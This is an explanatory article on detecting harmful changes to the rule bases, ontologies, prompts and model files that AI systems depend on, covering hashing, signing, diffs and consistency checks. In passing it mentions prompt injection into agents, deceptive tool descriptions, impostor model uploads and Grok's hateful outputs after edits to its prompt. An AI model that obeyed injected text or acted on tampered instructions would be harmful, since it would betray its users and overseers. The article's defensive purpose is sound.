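# Verifying that an AI system's rule base or ontology has not been altered in harmful ways

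## Rule bases, ontologies and the ways they change

A rule base is a set of if-then rules that a computer system uses to draw conclusions or decide what to do. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, such as medicine or banking, and the relations between them. Many AI systems use one or both. A hospital's software checks a prescription against them before accepting it, and a retailer's software may check a refund against them before letting a language model issue it. People, and increasingly software, edit these rules and definitions all the time, so their owners need a way to tell whether a change has done harm.

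A reviewer can check whether a rule base or ontology has the same text as before, whether it contradicts itself, and whether it still leads to the same conclusions. The reviewer can also check whether it meets its written requirements, whether its terms still mean what their authors intended, and whether its use harms anyone. A single edit can pass some of these checks and fail others.

### How a reasoner draws conclusions

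*Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung, Koopmann and Knorr, 2025) gives three examples of axioms, the statements that make up an ontology: every car has a prime mover; every prime mover is a diesel engine, a gas engine or an electric motor; and every car that has an electric motor as a part is an electric car. If someone adds the facts that c is a car, e is a part of c, and e is an electric motor, a reasoner can derive that c is an electric car, although nobody stated this. A reasoner is a program that computes what follows from an ontology or rule base.

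"Follows from" has an exact meaning here. The class and relation names that the axioms use, such as Car and hasPart, form the ontology's vocabulary, or signature. To the program, these names are only labels. An interpretation gives them meaning. It consists of a non-empty collection of things, together with a set of those things for each class name and a set of pairs of them for each relation name. "Every penicillin is a drug" is true in an interpretation if the set for Penicillin lies inside the set for Drug. A model, which is unrelated to a language model, is an interpretation that makes every axiom true. It can be pictured as a possible situation that the axioms allow. A statement follows from the ontology, or is an entailment of it, if it is true in every model.

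An ontology usually has infinitely many models, so reasoners look for a counterexample rather than checking every model. As Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006) point out in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, an ontology entails that every C is a D if no model contains a C that is not a D. The time this check takes depends on how much the language can express. In ALC, a standard logic for ontologies that includes "and", "or" and "not", it can take exponential time in the worst case. In EL, a less expressive logic without "or" and "not", it takes only polynomial time. The difference matters for large ontologies such as the medical terminology SNOMED CT, which already had more than 300,000 term definitions in 2008 (Konev, Ludwig and colleagues, 2014, *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL*).

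Adding an axiom to an ontology never removes an entailment, because a new axiom can only rule out models. Logicians call a logic with this property monotonic. Many rule languages are not monotonic. In logic programming, which Jung and colleagues treat alongside ontologies, a new rule or fact can undo an earlier conclusion, typically because the program had relied on the absence of information to the contrary.

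### Where AI systems use them

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examines drug allergy alerts at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. When a doctor orders a drug there, the record system compares it with the allergies in the patient's chart and interrupts the order if it finds a match. The match may be exact, as when a patient allergic to penicillin is prescribed penicillin, or it may rest on a commercial drug database that puts both drugs in one class (codeine and morphine) or one allergen group (the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim). The system raised 101,492 alerts in 2023, and only 9.7% of them were exact matches. The other 90.3% relied on the database's groupings, which are in effect an ontology, so an error in them would matter as much as an error in the alert rule.

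*Impact Assessment of the Allergy Fact Checker* describes an if-then algorithm in a hospital information system that searches for patients with an allergy label who have since received the same antibiotic or a related one. A trained person then reviews the list for labels that may be wrong.

Access policies are rule bases that determine who may do what. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon's cloud company AWS, has permit rules and forbid rules. According to Vatsa, Shome and colleagues' *AutoCedar* (2026), a request is allowed when at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. AWS now sells Cedar policies as a control on AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and evaluates it against the policies before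 allowing or denying access. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the rules sit outside the language model because nobody can guarantee in advance what the model will try to do, and an attacker may slip instructions into the text it reads.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, and an ontology defines the kinds of things and links. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists uses including Google's search, product recommendation at Amazon and Alibaba, and work on rare diseases at the hospital LMU Klinikum. Companies also connect knowledge graphs to language models. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on data infrastructure, describes a company agent whose memory for facts is based on the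 company's ontology and knowledge graph.

An agent also needs a description of the tools it can use. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, each tool has a name and an input schema, which lists the tool's parameters and their types. These descriptions form a small vocabulary that other rules can build on. AWS generates the vocabulary for its agent policies from them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, did the same for an agent that works with medical records. They gave a language model the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and a safety policy of 88 rules in plain English, and had it write the rules in Cedar. One of the resulting rules requires an allergy check before the agent orders medication.

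### A hospital with five lines

Consider an invented hospital whose ordering system runs on four axioms and one rule.

| In words | In logical notation |
|---|---|
| Amoxicillin is a penicillin. | Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin |
| Penicillins are drugs. | Penicillin ⊑ Drug |
| Erythromycin is a drug. | Erythromycin ⊑ Drug |
| Nothing is both a food and a drug. | Food ⊓ Drug ⊑ ⊥ |
| If a patient is allergic to penicillin and the ordered item is a penicillin, block the order. | PenicillinAllergy(p) ∧ orderedFor(x, p) ∧ Penicillin(x) → block(x) |

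The sign ⊑ means "every … is a …", ⊓ forms the class of things that belong to both of two classes, and ⊥ is the class with no members. Amoxicillin here is the class of all amoxicillin items the pharmacy could dispense.

Suppose a doctor orders item 17, a pack of amoxicillin, for a patient whose chart lists a penicillin allergy. The ordering system passes these facts to the reasoner, which uses "amoxicillin is a penicillin" to derive that item 17 is a penicillin. Both conditions of the rule now hold, so the system blocks the order. Doctors often give such patients erythromycin, an antibiotic from another family. If the doctor orders that instead, the reasoner derives only that the item is a drug, so the rule does not apply and the order goes through.

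The axioms do not settle whether erythromycin is a penicillin, because the erythromycin items lie inside the class of penicillins in some models and outside it in others. The system fills the order because it fills every order that no rule blocks. Cedar has the opposite default and denies every request that no rule permits. A missing permit rule in Cedar therefore locks somebody out, whereas a missing axiom in the hospital's system can let a dangerous drug through.

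Here are six changes, each of them to the original version.

1. Someone reorders the lines. Patients notice nothing, because every order gets the same decision as before.
2. Someone adds "Amoxicillin is a food". Any amoxicillin item would now be both a food and a drug, so the first order for one contradicts the axioms, and patients can no longer count on the system's answers.
3. Someone adds "Every drug is a penicillin". The system now refuses every drug, erythromycin included, to patients with a penicillin allergy.
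4. Someone deletes "Amoxicillin is a penicillin". The system lets amoxicillin through to patients who are allergic to it, and some of them may have a severe reaction.
5. Nobody touches the rule base, but the ordering system starts recording amoxicillin under a new code that no axiom mentions. Amoxicillin reaches allergic patients, and the five lines look exactly as they did.
6. Someone replaces "block" with "warn", following a new guideline. Doctors can now give penicillins to patients whose allergy label is wrong or out of date, and a patient with a real allergy depends on the doctor heeding the warning.

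The reordering is harmless because, as Konev and colleagues note, the order of axioms does not affect their meaning. The same is true of Cedar's rules. In a language that stops at the first matching rule, reordering could change the result.

In this hospital, adding knowledge about penicillins makes the system more restrictive and deleting it makes the system less so, because each extra entailment gives the rule one more item to block. The axiom added in change 3 therefore withholds treatment, and the deletion in change 4 allows a drug that should be blocked.

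The move from "block" to "warn" is the difficult case because it may well be right. Three hospitals made a similar change in July 2023, when they removed an alert against giving cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics, to patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. Doctors had long avoided doing so. *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* (Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 10% of people have a penicillin allergy on record, but fewer than 5% of those have clinically significant reactions of the immediate, antibody-driven kind. The study compared 118 patients from before the removal with 117 from after it, all with a penicillin allergy of at least intermediate risk and a condition for which a cephalosporin was the first choice. Before the removal, 27% received a cephalosporin; afterwards, 67%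 did. Nobody in either group had a recorded allergic reaction to one. The hospitals also updated their guidelines and trained staff in the same months, so the increase cannot be attributed to the alert's removal alone, and 235 patients are too few to rule out a rare reaction. Still, a looser rule seems to have served these patients better. Change 6 is riskier because it concerns penicillins themselves and because doctors get used to warnings. In Birmingham they overrode 98.9% of them.

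### Where changes come from

The most obvious source of change is editing by hand. Paschke (2006), in *Verification, Validation and Integrity of Distributed and Interchanged Rule Based Policies*, counts typing mistakes as the simplest source of error and expects more complex errors in large rule bases that several people design and maintain. Errors are hard to avoid partly because a rule cannot be judged alone. Vatsa and colleagues observe that rules that each look reasonable can together permit something no author intended.

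An edit can also mislead readers by adding a condition that looks like a restriction but loosens the policy. In an example from AWS, a policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 units. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it would not have received under the old policy.

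Owners also extend an ontology with axioms from elsewhere, or merge two ontologies that describe different parts of a domain and share some names. Ghilardi and colleagues warn that the unintended consequences "can be far from obvious". Trouble tends to start with the shared names. If the invented hospital imported a catalogue of foods and contaminants that included amoxicillin, and a careless conversion filed every entry under Food, the ontology would then contain "Amoxicillin is a food" even though nobody had typed it.

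Updates in connected systems can also change how rules behave, as when amoxicillin is recorded under a new code. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* lists changes to data codes, terminologies and outside modules among the usual causes of defects in clinical rules, and *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* adds new clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases and institutional policy. Where staff enter data can matter too. The prescribing system in *The appropriateness of penicillin allergy de-labelling by non-allergist clinical ward teams* has one section for allergies, which triggers alerts, and another for sensitivities, which does not. A nurse who mistakenly records a penicillin allergy as a sensitivity prevents the alert for that patient without changing any rule. Agents face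 a similar risk because the Model Context Protocol allows a server's set of tools to change over time.

Software now makes some of the changes itself. *AgentOnto* (2026) presents a data-analysis agent that works from an ontology of a company's data and refines it when feedback from its analyses reveals missing or incorrect definitions. Language models also write rules from scratch. Vatsa and colleagues compared machine-written Cedar policies with independently compiled reference policies in 200 cases. Policies that a language model wrote directly permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 132 cases (66%), so an owner who accepted such drafts unread would get a policy that departs from the reference about one time in three. Their own system, which has a reviewer approve the requirements piece by piece before the same model writes any policy, matched the reference in 178 cases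 (89%). Some AI systems have no written rules to inspect, because any rules they follow are stored in a neural network's trained weights.

The last source of change is tampering. An attacker who wants to hurt patients could delete "Amoxicillin is a penicillin", but a tired pharmacist could also delete it after mistaking it for a duplicate. The resulting text is identical, so the text alone can't show whether the deletion was malicious. When the system is an AI agent, the attacker may control part of its vocabulary. Under the Model Context Protocol, client software must treat a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This precaution makes sense because a dishonest server could describe a destructive tool as harmless.

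### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it is what people need. Paschke applies the old slogans for these, "building the product right" and "building the right product", to rule bases, and adds a third, "keeping the product right", for rule bases that change while in use. Paschke calls this integrity, and in practice it means writing down constraints that no update may break.

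Suppose the invented hospital's specification has one requirement, that the system block every penicillin order for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. If someone adds "Every drug is a penicillin", the system still meets that requirement and passes verification, but a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy gets no antibiotic. If someone instead replaces "block" with "warn" in the rule, the system violates its specification. But if the new guideline is sound, the specification is wrong, and somebody should have updated it on the same day.

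The two questions can have different answers even before anyone has written a rule, because of the choice of vocabulary. Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who wants the members of her band to be able to download her new album. One natural design gives every user a role and lets anyone with the role "band member" download the tracks, but this gives access to the members of every band on the site. A better design links each track to its album, the album to a band and the band to its members. Once the role-based design is in the schema, every later check uses the same terms and will miss the mistake, so a reviewer has to catch it while the schema is still a draft.

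## Unchanged text: detecting that an edit was made and who made it

After the invented hospital approves its five lines, it can check whether the file in use is still the one it approved. The check requires no knowledge of medicine or logic, and it takes a fraction of a second for a small file.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single character will almost certainly produce a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. The hospital can therefore store the file's hash when it approves the file and compute the hash again whenever the system loads it. If the two hashes match, the text is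 the same.

If an intruder replaces both the file and the stored hash, comparing hashes won't reveal the edit, but checking a digital signature will. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An intruder who edits the file can't produce a new valid signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the text hasn't changed since it was signed and that someone with the private key signed it.

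A signature does not reveal changes made before the file was signed. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition for AI security, points out that an insider could tamper with a trained model before the company publishes it. The guide recommends signing as early as possible and verifying as late as possible, ideally just before the software loads the file into memory. The same applies to rules. If the hospital verifies its file on the first of the month and the system loads it on the thirtieth, any edits made in between go unchecked.

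Private keys can also leak. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by issuing short-lived certificates to people who log in with an existing account, so they have no long-term key to guard. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signs each upload with the uploader's identity, and Sigstore's log records every signing.

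Such a log is useful only if nobody can rewrite it without being noticed. One way to ensure this is to include in each entry the hash of the previous entry. Altering or removing an old entry then breaks the match with the next one. An administrator could still recompute the whole chain, or cut off its most recent entries, so outsiders need to keep a copy of the latest hash.

Logs for ontologies can hold more detail. *Guidelines for a Dynamic Ontology* (Pittet, Cruz and Nicolle, 2012) describes storing the change history inside the ontology. Each record lists the operations, the date, the author and a link to the previous version. In the paper's example, based on a public wine ontology, one record shows that Perrine Pittet added the class StrawWine as a kind of DessertWine, and the next shows that she added a particular straw wine. This history helps colleagues who want to know why a class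 exists, but it offers little protection against an attacker. Anyone who can edit the ontology can also edit a record and put another person's name on it, unless the author has signed it.

### Putting an ontology in a standard form

A plain hash depends on every byte of the file, including bytes that have no effect on the meaning. Many ontologies use RDF, a web standard that breaks information into three-part statements such as "Amoxicillin, is a subclass of, Penicillin". These statements can be stored in any order and in several file formats without changing their meaning. Herman and Hogan (2023), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group*, note that a plain hash is enough if the recipient uses the file exactly as it arrived. If a program converts the file to another format on the way, the hash no longer matches, even though the statements are the same.

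The remedy is to hash a standard, or canonical, form of the content. Herman and Hogan give three steps: convert the data to this form, write it out as a sorted list of statements, and hash the list.

Sorting is not enough, because some things have no permanent name. For example, the hospital's axiom that nothing is both a food and a drug refers to the class of things that are both, which has no name. RDF represents that class with a blank node, which a program may label b0 today and b7 tomorrow. *RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (Longley, 2024) sets out the algorithm that the web standards body W3C now recommends. The algorithm computes a hash for each blank node from the statements that mention it. If no other blank node has the same hash, the algorithm can give the node its standard label immediately. If several share a hash, it follows their connections to more distant nodes to tell them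 apart.

Two datasets have the same canonical form if and only if they are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling blank nodes one for one can turn one dataset into the other. Most real data is quick to process, but an attacker can construct a dataset with so many lookalike blank nodes that the algorithm would run for an unreasonable time. Longley allows software to treat such an input as an attack and stop. Hashes can also differ because some programs convert language tags to lower case and others don't, even though RDF treats en-GB and en-gb as equal.

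Being isomorphic is also much narrower than having the same meaning. If someone rewrites the hospital's axiom as "nothing is both a drug and a food", the canonical hash changes, because RDF stores the parts of such a combination as an ordered list. The standard form therefore removes many false alarms, but not all, and it would be unsuitable for a rule language in which order matters.

Herman and Hogan also suggest that when one ontology imports another, the author can attach one of these hashes to the import link. A user can then verify that the imported ontology is the one the author worked with. If it differs, the combined ontology may lead to different conclusions on the user's machine.

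### Signing trained models

Signatures matter even more for a neural network, because nobody can read its weights to see what someone changed. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes two kinds of attack in the OpenSSF podcast *Signing the Future* (2026). Security researchers have uploaded malicious models under the same names as Meta's Llama models, to show that a model's name doesn't prove who made it. Interns have sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting the saved checkpoints from which training resumed.

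OpenSSF published its model-signing specification, OMS, in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it protects the many files that make up a model, such as weights, configuration and the tokenizer that splits text into units. OMS lists every file with its hash in a manifest and puts one signature over the whole manifest, in a separate file. To verify a model, a program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest. Signing all the files together prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with an altered configuration.

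Large models take a lot of computation to hash. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a catalogue entry for a 131-gigabyte Llama 3.1 model, and the largest models exceed a terabyte. CoSAI suggests hashing files in parallel and splitting very large files into portions. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on graphics processors and arranging the hashes in a tree, so that after a change only the affected parts need hashing again.

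NVIDIA has signed all its own models in that catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF released version 1.1 of the signing software in October 2025, with support for hardware security keys, and in July 2026 Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon. Maruseac also hoped that frameworks such as PyTorch would one day block models with invalid signatures from loading. For now, users have to check signatures themselves or trust the site they download from.

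The method isn't limited to weights, since the software treats a model as a collection of files. OpenSSF plans to extend it to datasets and to the instruction files that AI agents read. NVIDIA already signs "skills", which are folders of material that give an agent additional capabilities. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, strict verification should fail even if someone has only added a file to the folder. This rule is sensible because a new page of instructions can change an agent's behaviour as much as an edit to an existing page.

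A harder problem is that people often change models on purpose. Many users run a quantized version, with weights stored at lower precision to save memory. Quantizing changes every weight file, so the original signature no longer applies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the title of a 2026 paper on quantized models, describes this problem. CoSAI says that whoever transforms a model should sign the result and state which model it came from. The user then has to decide whether to trust each person in the chain of signed claims. OpenSSF is working on a format that would hold all these claims in one file. An early proposal put one claim on each line, but Maruseac notes that somebody could then delete a line.

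CoSAI says that a signature does not guarantee that a model performs well, treats people fairly or withstands attack. A producer can add a signed claim about a test score. The signature proves who made the claim, so users know whom to stop trusting if it turns out to be false.

### Comparing two versions

When a hash differs, someone has to find out what changed. Ordinary version-control software compares the text and lists the blocks that appear in only one version. This works well for a small edit, such as changing "block" to "warn", but when someone has reordered a large file, the list fills with lines that have only moved, and a reviewer can easily overlook a real deletion among them.

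A structural comparison instead compares classes and their places in the hierarchy. Hartung, Groß and Rahm (2010) use an invented catalogue of storage drives as an example in *Rule-based Generation of Diff Evolution Mappings between Ontology Versions*. The new version of the catalogue moves the categories "1.8" and "2½" from "Hard Disc Drives" to a new category, "Notebook", and the program reports the move. The new version also merges "DVD-ROM" and "CD-RW" into "Other". A simpler comparison would report both as deleted, and a shop might conclude that it no longer had a category for those products.

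The program starts from a list of which old classes correspond to which new ones. It counts a new class without a counterpart as an addition and an old class without one as a deletion. Further rules combine these basic changes into larger ones. For example, the program reports a merge if several old classes correspond to the same new class and to no other. Every change has an inverse, so the owner can also use the report to restore the old version. A mistake in the initial list of correspondences leads to a wrong report.

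Suppose someone at the hospital moved amoxicillin from Penicillin to directly under Drug. In a five-line ontology, a structural report of "amoxicillin moved from Penicillin to Drug" is barely easier to read than the edited text. In an ontology the size of SNOMED CT, where moving one class can move hundreds of others with it, a pharmacist would be much more likely to spot the problem in the structural report.

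Konev and colleagues object that structural comparison still depends on how the axioms are written. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" means the same as "whatever is not a penicillin is not amoxicillin", yet a structural comparison may report a change. They acknowledge, however, that an owner may well want to know about differences between versions that have the same entailments. The second wording of the amoxicillin axiom uses "not", which the simple logic EL lacks, so a fast reasoner built for EL may be unable to process it. Two versions can also contain conflicting comments, which have no logical meaning but which human editors rely on.

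### The six changes

Suppose the hospital stores all five lines, including the rule, in RDF, and compares each changed version with the original.

| Change | Plain hash | Canonical hash | Comparison of class hierarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lines reordered | Different | Same | No difference |
| 2. "Amoxicillin is a food" added | Different | Different | Amoxicillin gains a second parent, Food |
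| 3. "Every drug is a penicillin" added | Different | Different | Drug gains the parent Penicillin |
| 4. "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" deleted | Different | Different | Amoxicillin loses its only parent |
| 5. New code for amoxicillin | Same | Same | No difference |
| 6. "Block" replaced with "warn" | Different | Different | No difference |

With the canonical hash, the reordering does not trigger a false alarm at the hospital. Neither hash distinguishes the deletion, which endangers patients, from the switch to a warning, which may help them. The hierarchy comparison does not detect the switch because the rule is not part of the hierarchy. A text comparison would show it immediately.

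A signature also shows who signed the file. If an outsider deletes "Amoxicillin is a penicillin", the file no longer has a valid signature and the system can refuse to load it. But if a pharmacist with signing rights deletes the same line by mistake and signs the new version, the signature is valid. The hospital could require a second person's signature, which helps only if that person notices the mistake.

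None of the checks in the table detects the new amoxicillin code, because the code is outside the file. The hospital could include the ordering system's code list in the same signed manifest as the rules, much as OMS covers a model's configuration along with its weights. The hospital would then detect the new code, but someone would also have to review and sign every routine update to the list.

### Two incidents with Grok

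Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X. Its system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain English, plays a role similar to a rule base. In 2025, changes to these instructions twice led to a public scandal.

In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its prompts on GitHub.

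Authorship checks are designed for cases like this. If the servers had accepted only prompts signed by a reviewer, the edit would have had no effect unless its author could also obtain or forge a reviewer's signature.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI said that an update to its own software at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had unexpectedly brought in a set of outdated instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours. xAI did not describe it as unauthorized, so it would presumably have passed a signature check. The update also affected code upstream of the bot, so a hash of the usual prompt file alone might not have changed.

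By then xAI was publishing its prompts, which should have given outsiders a record of every change. But Willison found, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that one of the lines xAI blamed, about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", was missing from the published history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommended that it update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt.

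Comparing the complete instructions before and after the July update would have revealed the added lines, but it is less certain that a reviewer would have stopped them. Another line that xAI blamed told Grok to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect that in its response, which sounds like ordinary advice for a chatbot. According to xAI, this line led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread. The company identified the lines responsible only after running multiple experiments on the instructions.

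## Freedom from contradiction: what consistency checks find

A reasoner can check whether the new version of a rule base contradicts itself, and this requires no medical knowledge. A hash can show that the rule base has changed, and a comparison can list the changes, but neither shows whether the new version makes sense.

### Consistency and coherence

An ontology is consistent if it has at least one model, which is a possible situation in which all its axioms are true. It is coherent if each class it names has a member in at least one model.

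Adding "Amoxicillin is a food" (change 2) makes the invented hospital's ontology incoherent but not inconsistent. Since nothing can be both a food and a drug, the class of amoxicillin items must now be empty. A pharmacy that stocks only erythromycin still satisfies every axiom, so the ontology has a model. A contradiction arises when someone records an order for item 17, a pack of amoxicillin, because no model satisfies both the axioms and this fact.

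If the hospital checks only for consistency before loading any orders, it will approve the edit and discover the mistake when a patient needs amoxicillin. A coherence check finds the mistake before then.

Zhang and Luqi's *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* (1999) describes the same delay in rule bases. Two rules that draw opposite conclusions from the same condition do not contradict each other until some fact satisfies the condition. A rule base can therefore become inconsistent without anyone editing a rule. Zhang and Luqi recommend checking the rules against all the facts that could legitimately arise, and they note that this set usually changes over time.

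In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, not just statements about amoxicillin. A contradictory ontology has no models, so no model can be a counterexample to any statement. A short derivation gives the same result. Once item 17 is on order, the axioms entail that it is a food and, because it is a drug, that it is not a food. If item 17 is a food, then either item 17 is a food or item 30, a pack of erythromycin, is a penicillin. But item 17 is not a food, so item 30 must be a penicillin. The same steps would prove that item 30 is not a penicillin, or any other statement.

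An ontology reasoner normally reports the inconsistency instead of drawing such conclusions. The hospital then gets no usable answer about any order until someone repairs the ontology or removes the conflicting fact. A simpler rule engine may not check for contradictions. It would still derive that item 17 is a penicillin and block it for an allergic patient. But if two rules contradicted each other directly, the result could depend on which fired first.

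### How a reasoner locates a contradiction

A typical ontology reasoner checks whether the class of amoxicillin items can have a member by adding a hypothetical member, x, and then whatever the axioms require. After change 2, x must be a penicillin and therefore a drug, but it must also be a food. Nothing can be both, so the class must be empty.

Some axioms leave a choice, such as the earlier one that allows three kinds of prime mover. The reasoner tries one option and, if it meets a contradiction, goes back and tries another. It has found a model if it finishes without a contradiction, and no model exists if every option fails. Each further choice multiplies the number of combinations, which is one reason checks in expressive logics can take exponential time.

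Zhang and Luqi work through an example with five rules:

- If P and Q, then A.
- If Q and R, then B.
- If A and B, then W.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

The stored facts are P, Q and R. In any model these three are true, so A and B are also true. D would then be both true and false, so no model exists. Without R, B could be false and a model would exist.

A program can automate this argument with resolution, which combines pairs of statements until it reaches a contradiction or has nothing left to combine. A record of the steps shows which statements led to the contradiction, and Zhang and Luqi suggest using it to extract the conflicting rules, which in this case do not include the rule about W.

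Such a record may still include more statements than are needed to produce the contradiction. To get a minimal set, in which every statement is necessary for the contradiction, a program can remove one statement at a time, check again, and put the statement back only if the contradiction has disappeared. A large ontology can have several such sets, and a repair has to remove or change at least one statement in each.

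In the hospital, this procedure discards "Erythromycin is a drug" and keeps four axioms: amoxicillin is a penicillin, penicillins are drugs, nothing is both a food and a drug, and amoxicillin is a food. The reasoner cannot identify which of them is wrong, because deleting any one would restore coherence. A hurried editor might delete "Amoxicillin is a penicillin". The ontology would then pass the next check, but the system would stop blocking amoxicillin for allergic patients.

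### Four anomalies in rule bases

Engineers developed a wider set of checks for rule bases in the 1980s, when many companies were building expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) sorts the warning signs into four types of anomaly. To apply the definitions, people have to specify which inputs the system may receive, which conclusions count as its final output, and which combinations of statements are impossible, such as a person being both male and pregnant.

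| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would change no final conclusion, whatever the permitted input | "Professors are graduates", when other rules already lead from professor to PhD, from PhD to BSc and from BSc to graduate |
| Ambivalence | Some permitted input leads to an impossible combination of conclusions | A student who takes one graduate and one undergraduate course counts as both a graduate student and an undergraduate |
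| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to where it started | "Whoever has a degree is a graduate" and "every graduate has a degree" |
| Deficiency | Some permitted input leads to no final conclusion | Small items have a low cost and large items a high cost, but no rule covers medium ones |

Preece and colleagues call anomalies symptoms of probable errors, because a rule base can contain them and still work as intended. For example, the shortcut from professor to graduate may be there to save computing time. In another of their examples, a rule concludes that a tenured teacher is a "profesor". No other rule uses the misspelled word, so the rule is redundant by accident. Van Soest notes in *Consistency and Completeness of a Knowledge Base* that even a harmless duplicate can cause trouble later, because someone may change one copy and forget the other.

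A check for ambivalence covers every permitted input, so it would find change 2 before any doctor ordered amoxicillin. But it depends heavily on the list of impossible combinations. Suppose an editor at the hospital added a rule that warns about penicillins and forgot to delete the one that blocks them. The checker would report a conflict only if somebody had listed "block" and "warn" as incompatible.

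### From ONCOCIN to COVER

The first known program of this kind checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe published it in 1982. As Preece and colleagues describe it, the program built a table for each item the rules could draw a conclusion about, with one row per rule and one column per condition. It compared every pair of rows to find duplicates and conflicts, then looked for combinations of conditions that no row covered.

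Comparing rules in pairs takes little computation, since even 100 rules make only 4,950 pairs. Looking for missing rules takes much more, because 30 yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations. This search was feasible for ONCOCIN because the designers had already divided the rules into small groups.

The program missed any problem that involved a chain of rules. Lockheed's CHECK, from 1985, added a search for loops but otherwise still compared rules in pairs. CHECK reported a conflict only if two rules had the same conditions, so it would miss the conflict between "if P and Q, then R" and "if Q, then not R".

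KB-Reducer, which Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, could follow chains of rules. For each conclusion, it worked out every minimal set of inputs that would lead to it. The rules were ambivalent if one permitted set of inputs could lead to an impossible combination of conclusions. The method required an order in which each rule came after the rules it depended on. No such order exists if the rules form a loop, so KB-Reducer could detect a loop but then couldn't check the rule base for anything else.

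In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), Preece and Shinghal reported the results of running their checker, COVER, on five expert systems. Three were in use: TAPES selected products for a manufacturer, DISPLAN planned care for Britain's health service, and DMS1 diagnosed faults for the telephone company Bell Canada. The other two were demonstration systems, one for diagnosing faults at NASA and one for diagnosing neurological conditions. The developers had already tested all five to their satisfaction and delivered them.

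COVER found anomalies in every system it examined, and these were frequently errors. Preece's later review, *Building the Right System Right*, counts 10 anomalies in the NASA system, which had 170 rules or similar elements, and all 10 were redundancies. It counts 25 in TAPES, which had 230 such elements: 5 redundancies, 4 conflicts and 16 deficiencies. The review does not separate the errors from the harmless anomalies, but it reports that COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in each system.

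One NASA rule was supposed to detect that an automatic control had failed to correct a roll. It required the control to be off and the gyroscope to be on, a combination that could not occur, so the rule never fired. It should have required both to be on. In DISPLAN, one rule concluded that a homeless patient was not going home, while another marked every home-assessment category, including "going home", as irrelevant for homeless patients. The system could therefore answer the same question with both "no" and "irrelevant". A reader could easily miss this because neither rule looks wrong on its own.

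Preece and Shinghal found three kinds of anomaly that were often harmless. Some loops were deliberate. Some missing rules covered cases in which the system should do nothing, as the invented hospital does when a doctor orders erythromycin. Some rules appeared redundant but were not. For example, DMS1 had a rule for three warning lamps and a more specific rule for the same three lamps plus a fourth, each with its own advice about which circuit cards to replace. When all four lamps were lit, both rules matched, and the system used the first one. It gave the right advice because the designers had put the more specific rule first, and swapping the two would have changed that advice.

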